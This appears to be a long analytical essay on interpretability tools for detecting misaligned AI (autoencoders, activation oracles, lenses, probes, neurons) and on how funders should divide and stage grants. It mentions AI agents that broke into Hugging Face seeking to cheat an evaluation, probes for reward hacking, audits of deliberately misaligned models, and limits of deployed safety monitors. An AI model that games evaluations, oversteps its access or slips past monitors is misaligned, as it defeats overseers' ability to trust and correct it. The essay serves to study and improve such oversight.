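| Claude's deliberate falsehoods | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

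Reconstruction was therefore almost as good when more than 99% of the claims were wrong. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word seems to carry much of the information needed for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. As with SAEs, a method can get better at reconstruction without producing truer explanations.

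The experiment used a small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's setup for that model, and not all of its results were bad. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 steps. Training removes words that don't help to rebuild the activation, but it can keep false words if they help.

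*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes an attempt to reward the verbalizer for stating facts that match the text. This worked on one model, but the reward checks only for exact word matches, so it could make descriptions of the text more accurate without reducing invented thoughts. As a precaution, Anthropic looks for themes that recur over several tokens, then checks them with another method.

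A verbalizer's description can also be true without coming from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that verbalizers may need training on the same kind of data as the model they inspect, as one would expect if they draw on their own knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that its experiments can't separate information in the activation from the verbalizer's own knowledge, because the verbalizer and the model it monitors start from the same base model.

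This matters for the auditing result because the NLA there began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the invented Oxford study. When it named the study, it may have been drawing on what it had already learned rather than on the model's activations. Either way, an auditor finds out what the model has learned, but in the first case the output would mislead someone who wants to know what the model is thinking at that moment.

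NLAs also take too much compute for some uses. At 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. NLAs are therefore better suited to investigating one puzzling transcript than to monitoring everything. They also rest on the assumption that words can express whatever matters in an activation, and that rewarding reconstruction will produce descriptions that include it.

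### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is usually a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study, trained to answer questions such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" The researcher inserts the model's activations into the oracle's prompt, one for each token, and adds the question. The training examples have known answers. In one, the model has a hidden instruction to talk about quantum mechanics, and the oracle must infer from the activations how the model will engage the user.

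The best safety result comes from Adam Karvonen, who had worked on SAEBench, and colleagues. Their oracles recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that never came up in its conversations. The test was well chosen because, under the definitions in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a tool that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only if the activations contain information missing from the text. The secrets were planted, so this is again a level-3 result, and the baseline to beat is questioning the model in ordinary language.

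An oracle can use the question to invent a plausible answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, the oracle made up a story about a memorable brand name. Rewording a question could also shift scores by about ten percentage points. An NLA isn't given a question, so if it mentions Russian, that is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

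A user also can't rely on the oracle to admit doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence reveals little about whether it is right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so a "no" may mean only that the oracle can't put the concept into words. The approach assumes that an oracle trained on questions with known answers will also be right about questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether a future model is being deceptive.

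### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a method for finding which words an activation makes the model more likely to write. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one fixed table for each layer. Multiplying an activation by its layer's table gives a list of words, which may include concepts the model is using but hasn't written. Anthropic used the lens to find what it calls a mental workspace in Claude, which holds thoughts that don't appear in the output. This is a level-2 (basic science) result.

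In October 2026, Anthropic published the J++ lens, a refinement by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey. The original lens gives every position equal weight, although some are very noisy. Suppose an activation's effect on the word "test" is measured as 1, 1 and −5 at three positions, and the −5 is noise. The average is −1, so the lens would show the activation pushing the model away from "test". The J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a table for each group and learns how much weight to give each one, which mostly means discarding the bad ones. In the example, discarding the −5 would restore the value of 1.

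On the team's tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens or another variant, the R-lens. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result like preliminary remarks at a lab meeting. The team compared the lens only with other lenses, just as many SAE papers compared a new design only with older SAEs. The result shows that the lens is improving, but not whether a safety team should prefer it to a probe.

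Outsiders can at least test the lens cheaply on open models. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) ran the lens backwards on a laptop to turn a few words into a steering direction for Qwen3-1.7B. This worked well for simple behaviour such as writing in capitals, but was brittle for behaviour that a few words can't capture. The lens may have the same weakness when used as a monitor, since no single word means "deceiving the user while appearing helpful".

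It also assumes that one table per layer is adequate in every context, and that directions have stable meanings. Probes, steering and SAEs share the second assumption. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges it with two experiments. In one, a single steering direction made a model do four different tasks at four different strengths. In the other, two directions each produced their own task, but their sum produced an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the directions to behave this way, so the experiments show that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Hewitt grants that probes and steering often work, and recommends judging them by strong tests instead of by the theory behind them.

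### Probes in deployed systems

Probes have the best record of any method here. Google's probes for cyberattack requests have already reached level 4. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use a probe as a first filter and send only suspicious cases to a model that takes more compute to run.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it passes about 10,100 to the larger model, 95 of them harmful. The larger model checks 99% fewer requests, but it never receives the five harmful ones that the probe missed, so the system can't catch more than 95% of harmful requests, however good the larger model is.

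A model's own misbehaviour is harder to detect than misuse, where the danger is in the request. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers trained probes to detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent test would be useful, but the problem is real. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation.

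Probes depend on having examples of the behaviour and on future cases resembling them. Developers can collect plenty of examples of cheating on tasks, because they can often check whether the agent did the work, but they may have none of long-term scheming. The lack of examples for behaviours like scheming was part of the original case for SAEs and is now part of the case for NLAs and oracles.

The decline in written reasoning that worries Lindsey makes a good monitor more valuable without making any particular monitor more likely to work.

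### Back to single neurons

Cammarata's October 2026 essay argues that neurons are less tangled than they seemed. One well-known neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The last layer of its network, the image model InceptionV1, looked incoherent, but Cammarata attributes this to the network's design. After standard improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

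Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many jobs that seem unrelated grew out of an earlier one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and whether weak activity counts, as Cammarata acknowledges. A generous judge can nearly always find some link between two topics. It would be fairer to test whether someone can predict when a neuron will be active from its description.

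Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran that test on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* and predicted activity with 95% accuracy. But they compared passages that activate the neuron with random text, which makes the task easier, as it did for SAE latents. In a stricter test, AI agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do with a wrong description.

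Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers, and its loss rose by 2.9%. That rise would cancel more than half of the model's improvement over its predecessor if their losses were 2.0 and 2.1. inneratom-ai adds that the calculation leaves out a part of the network that is always on. With that part included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 8%. In two other models of this type, sorting the text into groups with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did. Some of their apparent selectivity may therefore come from the sorting rather than from the neurons.

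Other critics object to the conclusions people have drawn. Christopher Potts, who has defended interpretability against sceptics, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because people could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer.

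The best evidence on usefulness comes from the Anthropic Fellows Program. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple search pick neurons for a given purpose, without labelled examples or extra training. These neurons worked as well as trained methods for steering. They usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but generally better than searches for keywords or similar passages. They also cost much less than SAEs because the neurons are already part of the model.

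Two further uses are closer to what a safety team needs. Studying neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had put into a model. It also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, seem to hide it instead. If that holds up, developers would need to know before relying on such methods for open models, which anyone can modify. The unlearning result is at level 2, and the auditing work is at level 3 because it used models that researchers had deliberately altered. Both depend on the assumption that a neuron's strongest activity reveals most of what it does.

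### What if the SAE premise was partly wrong?

If neurons are readable after all, the SAE bet depended on a sixth assumption, that neurons were too tangled to use. Otherwise there was little reason to develop a replacement. Almost nobody thought to give this assumption a probability. At 80% each, the original five assumptions gave the full bet about a one-in-three chance, and a sixth at 80% lowers that to about one in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

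But readable neurons don't explain the main failure of SAEs in 2025, which was that they did worse than probes and prompts. Those tools use labels or instructions, and SAEs would have done worse than them whether or not superposition exists. Neurons usually do worse than trained classifiers too.

SAEs can still be useful even if neurons are readable. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. Simple arithmetic supports the first expectation. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and each adds its own fixed direction to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions can all be at right angles to each other, so the rest have to overlap. Anthropic trained its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet on the residual stream, where researchers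 still need a way to separate overlapping concepts.

The neurons' own output directions might be able to do that. They form a dictionary that needs no extra training, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in the model they studied adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, though the automated description of when it is active doesn't mention John. Researchers who judged neurons only by what activates them could easily have concluded that this one mixes unrelated concepts. An SAE now has to outperform both this dictionary and a probe.

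### Questions a forecaster could answer

The table turns each bet into a question that closes on 31 December 2027. The last row is a checkable version of Dario Amodei's 2025 goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027. A dash means the evidence doesn't support a probability.

| Bet | Baseline | Resolves YES if | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoders | The same AI auditor and budget without an NLA | A team outside Anthropic audits at least five deliberately misaligned models without their training data, and auditors with an NLA find the cause at least twice as often | – |
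| Activation oracles | An AI interviewer that can only talk to the model | Over at least ten models with different planted secrets, the oracle recovers more secrets for the same computing cost | – |
| Jacobian lens | A linear probe trained on labelled examples | The J++ lens has at least as high an AUROC at telling safety tests from ordinary use, on kinds of test absent from the probe's training data | – |
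| Deployed probes | A language model that reads the whole transcript | A probe detects a kind of reward hacking absent from its training data with no more errors, at a tenth of the cost or less | – |
| Single neurons | The five standard classifiers from the study of 113 datasets | Adding classifiers built on a few neurons to that toolkit raises the average test AUROC by at least 0.01 | 10% |
| Amodei's goal | Auditors with the same budget who use only ordinary testing | In a blind audit of at least 20 models with different planted faults and 20 clean ones, auditors with interpretability tools find more than half the faults, find significantly more than the baseline team, and wrongly accuse at most two clean models | 5% |

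The first five questions are void if nobody runs the comparison, so that a NO is evidence against the method itself. Two probabilities are rough judgements. Neurons get 10% because SAE probes failed a similar test on the same datasets and neurons have usually lost to trained classifiers elsewhere.

Amodei's goal resolves NO if nobody demonstrates it, because Anthropic set the target for itself. The deadline in the table is the generous reading of "by 2027". NLAs found one planted motive in at most 15% of attempts without the training data. A YES requires finding more than half of at least 20 different faults within 13 months, in an unusually large blind test that somebody would have to organise. Combining interpretability with ordinary testing might bring a laboratory closer to the goal as Amodei worded it, but wouldn't show how much interpretability had contributed.

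## How should a funder divide, stage and withdraw money?

Funders have to choose among these methods before the six questions resolve, and some of the methods they back will fail. They can reduce the cost by backing methods that would fail for different reasons and by testing each one before spending most of the money.

### Who pays for interpretability?

Laboratories probably pay for most interpretability research, but they don't publish what they spend on it. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest outside funder of AI safety. According to its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The post doesn't give a separate figure for interpretability.

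Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 funders expect to give to AI safety this year. The figures add up to about $1.85 billion, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for 54%. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The funders are also less independent than they appear. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, although different people evaluated the proposals.

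Records of individual grants give a misleading picture of interpretability funding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) found only $1.04 million in itemised interpretability grants, and concluded that scientific attention to the subject runs about 37 times ahead of its funding. That ratio is unreliable, because three grants from Open Philanthropy alone total almost $2.6 million. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* records $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* records $743,500 for Christopher Potts's research, and Longterm Wiki also lists $1,095,017 over two years for David Bau's.

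Estimates of staff may be a better guide. The table shows some of the areas covered by *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*.

| Area | Full-time equivalents | Funders listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | None listed |
| Sparse dictionary learning, including SAEs | 50–100 | "Everyone, roughly" |
| Monitoring concepts in activations | 50–100 | Coefficient Giving, Anthropic, academic groups |
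| Steering | 20–100 | Coefficient Giving, Anthropic |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, academic groups |
| Tracing behaviour to training data | 30–60 | Academic groups |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI, Coefficient Giving |
| How structure develops during training | 10–50 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |

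The estimates are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each area and the areas overlap. They suggest that about one in eight interpretability researchers worked on sparse dictionary learning. Yet the review lists 44 publications there, more than in any other area of interpretability, for the same year in which SAEs lost most of their comparisons with simpler methods. Someone who judged the agenda by its number of publications would not have noticed the problem.

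The largest funder was already looking beyond sparse autoencoders. In a call for proposals, Open Philanthropy (2025) planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety, seven of them on making models more transparent. It wanted new ways to find the concepts in a model, "with a focus on diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders". It also asked for benchmarks and gave priority to practical applications, noting that people had found few cases where interpretability outperformed methods that don't look inside the model. Applications closed about three weeks after Google DeepMind published its negative results, so the funder had set these priorities without them.

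### What will laboratories fund anyway?

A grant achieves little if a laboratory would have paid for the work anyway. Google and Anthropic already use probes on their own models and have commercial reasons to keep improving the probes. The same goes for systems that block harmful requests. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that over 100 people work on such systems, with funding from most of the big laboratories. Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research likely to help within 18 months, so outside money will probably make more difference to slower work.

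A funder's money will also make more difference to independent comparisons. A laboratory that has spent a year on a tool has little reason to pay an outsider to show that a cheaper one works as well. Google DeepMind published its own negative results on SAEs, but only a year and a half after the first major papers.

Laboratories pay for some outside research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund started by the UK's AI Security Institute, to support ideas that people can pursue outside the leading laboratories. Manifund lists Anthropic and Microsoft among the fund's other backers. A donor should therefore ask who else has seen a proposal before assuming nobody else will fund it.

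For some projects, access to models is a bigger obstacle than money. Outsiders can read activations freely only in open models, and METR couldn't even query the main model involved in OpenAI's July incident. A funder who wants to know whether a tool works on a leading commercial model should get the developer's agreement before paying anyone to test it.

### Spread money across assumptions

Suppose a funder backs four methods, each with a 20% chance of paying off. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one pays off is:

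1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

Now suppose that all four depend on the same assumption, which has a 40% chance of being true. If it is true, each method works half the time, independently of the others. If it is false, none of them works. Each method still has a 20% chance, but the chance of at least one success is much lower:

0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 37.5%

It can never exceed 40%, however many such methods the funder adds. If two of the methods depend on one assumption and two on another, and the assumptions are independent, the chance rises again:

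1 − (1 − 0.4 × 0.75)² = 51%

The expected number of successes is 0.8 in all three cases, so spreading the money helps only if the first success is worth more than later ones. That seems likely for interpretability, because a second reliable way to detect deception would add less than the first.

A funder can be justified in backing a method that looks worse on its own if it doesn't rely on the same assumption as a method already funded. Suppose adding a second method that shares the first one's assumption raises the chance of at least one success from 20% to 30%. An unrelated method would raise it by the same amount with only a 12.5% chance of success.

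Shared assumptions also make it worth funding methods one after another. If the first of the four fails, the chance that their common assumption is true falls from 40% to 25%, and each remaining method's chance of success falls from 20% to 12.5%. If the first succeeds, each remaining method's chance rises to 50%. A funder who starts all four at once pays for the other three before learning the first one's result.

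Methods that sound like different bets can depend on nearly the same assumptions, as Gated SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs and transcoders do. The table shows four assumptions behind the methods of late 2026.

| Method | Concepts have stable directions | Training examples resemble the dangerous cases | Better reconstruction means truer explanations | Words can express what matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Yes | No | Yes | For the labels |
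| Linear probes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Natural language autoencoders | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Activation oracles | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jacobian lens | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Single neurons | Yes | No | No | For the labels |
| Tracing behaviour to training data | No | No | No | No |

SAEs, probes and the Jacobian lens would all work less well if directions often changed their meaning, as they did in Hewitt's experiments, so a portfolio of all three is less varied than it looks. SAEs and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) both depend on reconstruction, though they look very different. Probes and NLAs share none of the four assumptions, so they make a better pair.

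Tracing behaviour to training data also diversifies the portfolio, because it involves looking for the examples that caused a behaviour instead of reading activations. It has its own assumption, that particular examples are responsible, which was true when Claude answered English prompts in Russian.

Methods can also fail together because researchers test them on the same materials. For example, four grants to test SAEs only on Gemma Scope would have produced less evidence than four independent tests.

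### Pay for a test first

Suppose an agenda costs 10 units of money and has a 20% chance of producing something worth 40. Its expected net value is 0.2 × 40 − 10 = −2, so a funder who had to pay for all of it in advance should refuse.

But suppose the funder can spend 2 of the 10 on a comparison with a strong baseline, and pay the other 8 only if the method passes. Suppose also that 80% of the agendas that will eventually succeed pass this test, as do 20% of the rest. The table shows what happens to 100 such agendas.

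| | Will succeed | Won't succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Passed and funded in full | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Stopped | 4 | 64 | 68 |

The tests cost 200, the second payments cost 256, and the 16 successes are worth 640, so the net value is 184, or +1.84 per agenda. An agenda that passes the test has a 50% chance of success, up from 20% before it. The drawback is that the funder wrongly stops 4% of all agendas, which is one in five of those that would have succeeded.

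All of this depends on the test distinguishing agendas that will succeed from those that won't. If 80% of the agendas that won't succeed pass too, passing doesn't help the funder choose between them, and the expected net value is −2 again. Reconstruction error had a similar weakness as a test for SAEs.

A cheaper test makes staging more attractive. If AI agents could run the comparison for 0.5 instead of 2, and nothing else changed, the net value would rise from 1.84 to 3.34.

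### When an early test does harm

A young method may fail a test because nobody has yet learned how to use it. If only 40% of future successes passed the test in the example, the expected net value would fall to −0.72. Just over half of them would have to pass for the agenda to be worth starting.

A funder who gave up on SAE steering after *AxBench*, for example, would have missed the better scores that Arad and colleagues got a few months later, though SAE steering still didn't beat prompting.

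Early tests are also less useful when success would be extremely valuable. Suppose success in the example were worth 200 instead of 40. Funding the whole agenda in advance would have an expected net value of 30, compared with about 27 if the funder stopped after a failed test. An agenda that fails the test still has a 6% chance of success, which is worth 12, more than the remaining cost of 8. The funder should therefore continue whatever the result, so the test is a waste of money. In this example, that is true whenever success is worth more than 136.

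This supports Richard Ngo's case for curiosity, since major discoveries may be worth far more than 14 times what they cost. But anyone can say their own agenda might lead to such discoveries, and supporters of enumerative safety could have said it about SAEs. A funder could set aside a fixed share of the budget, perhaps 15%, for work that doesn't have to beat a baseline, so that researchers compete for that share instead of all claiming an exemption. Researchers could write down surprising predictions in advance, and the funder could later check whether they came true.

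Delay is another drawback of staging. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and make plans. In the original example, staging is worthwhile unless waiting for the test destroys at least about 29% of the value of success. A three-month test is unlikely to do that, but a two-year test might if powerful AI arrives within a few years. The funder can shorten the delay by paying salaries during the test and agreeing on the second payment in advance.

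### What belongs in the first grant?

The first grant should pay for the baseline as well as the new method. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic foundation, came close to this in its 2026 call for interpretability proposals, which offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years, according to Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026). The grants website Granted AI reports that the foundation sought steering methods that outperform traditional fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders had fallen well short of that in *AxBench*. Schmidt Sciences called supervised probing the best current method for detecting deception, so a probe is the obvious baseline for that task.

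Spending a fifth of a $750,000 grant on the test, as in the example, would provide $150,000. The agreement should specify the task, the baseline, the required margin of improvement over it and the date. It should also allow for a stronger baseline, since SAE probes lost more than half of their wins on whole texts once Kantamneni and colleagues built a better ordinary probe. A grantee who only had to beat the older probe would have looked far more successful.

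The margin required to release money has to be larger than the noise in the test. On the noisier SAE tests that Chanin checked, a rule that released money for a gain of 0.01 would have done so almost at random.

Someone other than the grantee should run the deciding comparison. Grantees know best how to get good results from their own method, but they have little reason to work equally hard on its rivals. The funder could have the grantee supply the tool and instructions while an outside team builds the baselines and keeps the test data secret.

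Schmidt Sciences is organising something similar, a competition in which red teams create deceptive behaviour in language models and blue teams try to detect it. Schmidt Sciences says the blinded design will force the blue teams to show that their tools work on behaviour they don't know about in advance, which was the original hope for SAEs. David Bau, who wrote *In Defense of Curiosity*, is one of the organisers. It would be useful to include a team that can only talk to the models, because otherwise the competition could show that interpretability tools find deception without showing that they are needed to find it.

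Schmidt Sciences also tells grantees that their progress meetings with its staff are "not evaluative". Researchers may be more willing to discuss a failed experiment if they can't lose their grant over it. A funder can keep these meetings friendly and still base the second payment on a separate outside test.

### Deciding when to stop

After a disappointing result, supporters can nearly always find a good reason to continue, as they could with SAEs in early 2025. That is why a funder should write the stopping rule before seeing any results. For SAEs, a rule written when Gemma Scope came out in mid-2024 might have read:

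*By 31 March 2025, an outside team will add SAE probes to a set of standard classifiers on at least 100 datasets. If this doesn't raise the average test AUROC by at least 0.01, we will stop paying for new SAE designs meant for detection. Grants for discovering unknown concepts will continue, under a separate test.*

The study of 113 datasets would have triggered this rule, because adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. Such a rule is easy to write in hindsight, and a funder in 2024 might have chosen a less informative task. But limiting the rule to detection would have been sensible even then, because a rule that ended all SAE funding would have stopped the later work on discovery.

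Some large grants already have conditions. Resolution, a new AI safety laboratory led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that $52 million of this depends on hiring targets and compute requirements. These conditions help the funder avoid giving an organisation more than it can use, but they don't show whether the research is working, since a laboratory can hire on schedule while its main idea fails. Much of Resolution's work is theoretical, so an early test may be hard to design, but the funder could still ask outside experts to judge an agreed result before it pays the conditional money.

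A funder also has to decide what happens to people when the money stops. The FTX Future Fund shows how badly this can go. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, the fund pledged about $160 million at its launch in 2022 and had paid out $18.7 million in identifiable AI safety grants when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November, after which some recipients had to return money.

Planned withdrawals can be much gentler. Coefficient Giving decided in February 2026 to wind down its Forecasting Fund. In an update to its *Request for Proposals*, the funder promised to finish evaluating the proposals it had received, but warned that it would probably fund fewer than it had announced. According to Manifund, when the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August, it set aside about $2.8 million, mostly for people who had already applied, and $0.9 million to start a successor.

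When a method fails, a final grant of perhaps six months could let researchers publish their negative results, release their code and move to something else. The published failures would help build the record of past experiments that interpretability forecasters lack. Ceasing to fund the researchers along with the method would also be a mistake. Kantamneni went from testing SAEs to helping develop NLAs, and people who have seen a method fail may be especially good at testing the next one.

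### Keeping abandoned lines alive

Lines of research can return after years of neglect, as the study of single neurons did in 2026. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* concludes that "going quiet is not the same as dying". The last event it records for reward modelling, which trains a model to predict what people will prefer, is from 2017, but the idea became part of the standard way to train chatbots, and there were 1,777 related papers in 2025. Other lines mostly faded, including agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents.

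A small grant can keep someone working on a neglected subject. In July 2023, donors on the grant platform Manifund gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher, and $2,500 to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Bloom's grant paid for six months of research and that he used it to release SAE Lens, a software library many interpretability researchers now use. People at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used Neuronpedia's tools. Manifund was choosing its best grants to show donors, so we can't infer from these examples how often such small grants achieve anything.

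Manifund's most striking calculation is weaker evidence. In 2023, Manifund gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, which studies how structure develops during training and later merged into Resolution. Manifund values that early stake at $7.6 million because of Resolution's $160 million grant. But that grant reflects a later funder's enthusiasm, not a research result. In 2024, someone could have used the same reasoning to call the first grants for SAEs a great success.

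A funder could preserve a line of research by paying one person part-time to maintain its code and repeat a standard test on each new generation of open models. Suppose this costs 0.1 units a year, there is a 5% chance each year that restarting the line becomes worth 5 units, and half of that value would be lost if nobody had maintained it. The grant is then worth 0.05 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.125 units a year, slightly more than it costs. If the line would have recovered just as quickly without the grant, the grant is worth nothing.

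The funder also needs to know what would justify a larger grant. For SAEs, the table suggests conditions that are easier to check than Google DeepMind's.

| Change | Condition for funding SAE research again |
|---|---|
| SAEs lose less information | In two outside tests, a probe on the SAE's reconstructions scores within 0.01 AUROC of a probe on the true activations for unfamiliar harmful requests. In Google DeepMind's test it scored 0.048 lower. |
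| A rival method gets worse | Auditors who read only models' written reasoning find significantly fewer planted faults than a year earlier, and SAEs recover at least half of the loss more cheaply than probes do. |
| SAEs become cheaper | Training an SAE takes a tenth of the compute, with no loss on the same tests. |
| SAEs prove better at discovery | They find more true differences between models than a language model does at the same cost. |

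Only two of these require SAEs to become more accurate or more informative, so someone who watched only for better SAEs could miss a good reason to return.

### A few large grants or many small ones?

Coefficient Giving has recently moved towards larger grants, and wants to "bet big from the start" where it has strong conviction. Its $160 million grant for Resolution is its largest ever for AI safety, and it has approved over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research.

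Some projects have little chance of success on a small budget. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of success with 10 units of money but only a 4% chance with 5. A funder who splits 10 units between two such projects has about an 8% chance of at least one success, compared with 20% from fully funding one of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution argues that its combination of automated research and theory needs a big organisation with a lot of compute. In interpretability, training SAEs for a leading commercial model needed a large budget, but comparing those SAEs with probes didn't.

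Large grants also take less staff time per dollar. Manifund estimates that the equivalent of 75 people at Coefficient Giving work on AI safety, which works out to about $13 million per person this year. Replacing the grant to Resolution with $750,000 grants would have meant finding and assessing 213 projects.

One large grant can still pay for varied research. Reed (2026) describes Resolution as pursuing a portfolio of neglected research bets. Its leaders can move people from a failing project to a promising one faster than an outside funder could. But the same leaders choose all the projects and may share a mistaken assumption without noticing. They also have less reason than an outsider to say that their main approach has failed, particularly if they will soon need more money.

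Fast approval makes these mistakes harder to catch. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and the funder approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. This is reasonable for small grants, where delay may do more harm than an occasional mistake. For very large grants, it would be worth paying an outside critic to look for assumptions the new grant shares with the rest of the portfolio.

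A large funder needs to diversify more than a small one. If Coefficient Giving backs the wrong assumption, other funders may be too small to compensate, so it needs a balanced portfolio of its own. A small donor can rely on others for balance and give everything to one neglected project. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 in grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because those people know of opportunities that large funders miss. This is plausible for a donor with specialist knowledge, but less so for one who reads the same papers as everyone else.

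For a funder between these extremes, the table gives one way to divide $10 million over two years. The amounts are rough judgements.

| Use | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| First grants to eight teams | $2.4 million | $300,000 each, covering at least four different assumptions, with a baseline test within six months |
| Second grants | $4 million | Only for teams that pass |
| Outside tests and benchmarks | $1.5 million | Testers publish whatever the result |
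| Exploratory research | $1.5 million | No baseline, but researchers record predictions in advance |
| Abandoned lines | $0.6 million | Small grants, with a standard test every year |

If about a third of the teams pass, as in the staging example, two or three will share the $4 million. If none passes, the funder should keep the money for a new set of methods instead of lowering the standard. A donor with $1 million could pay for only the outside tests, which cost relatively little and produce results every other funder can use.
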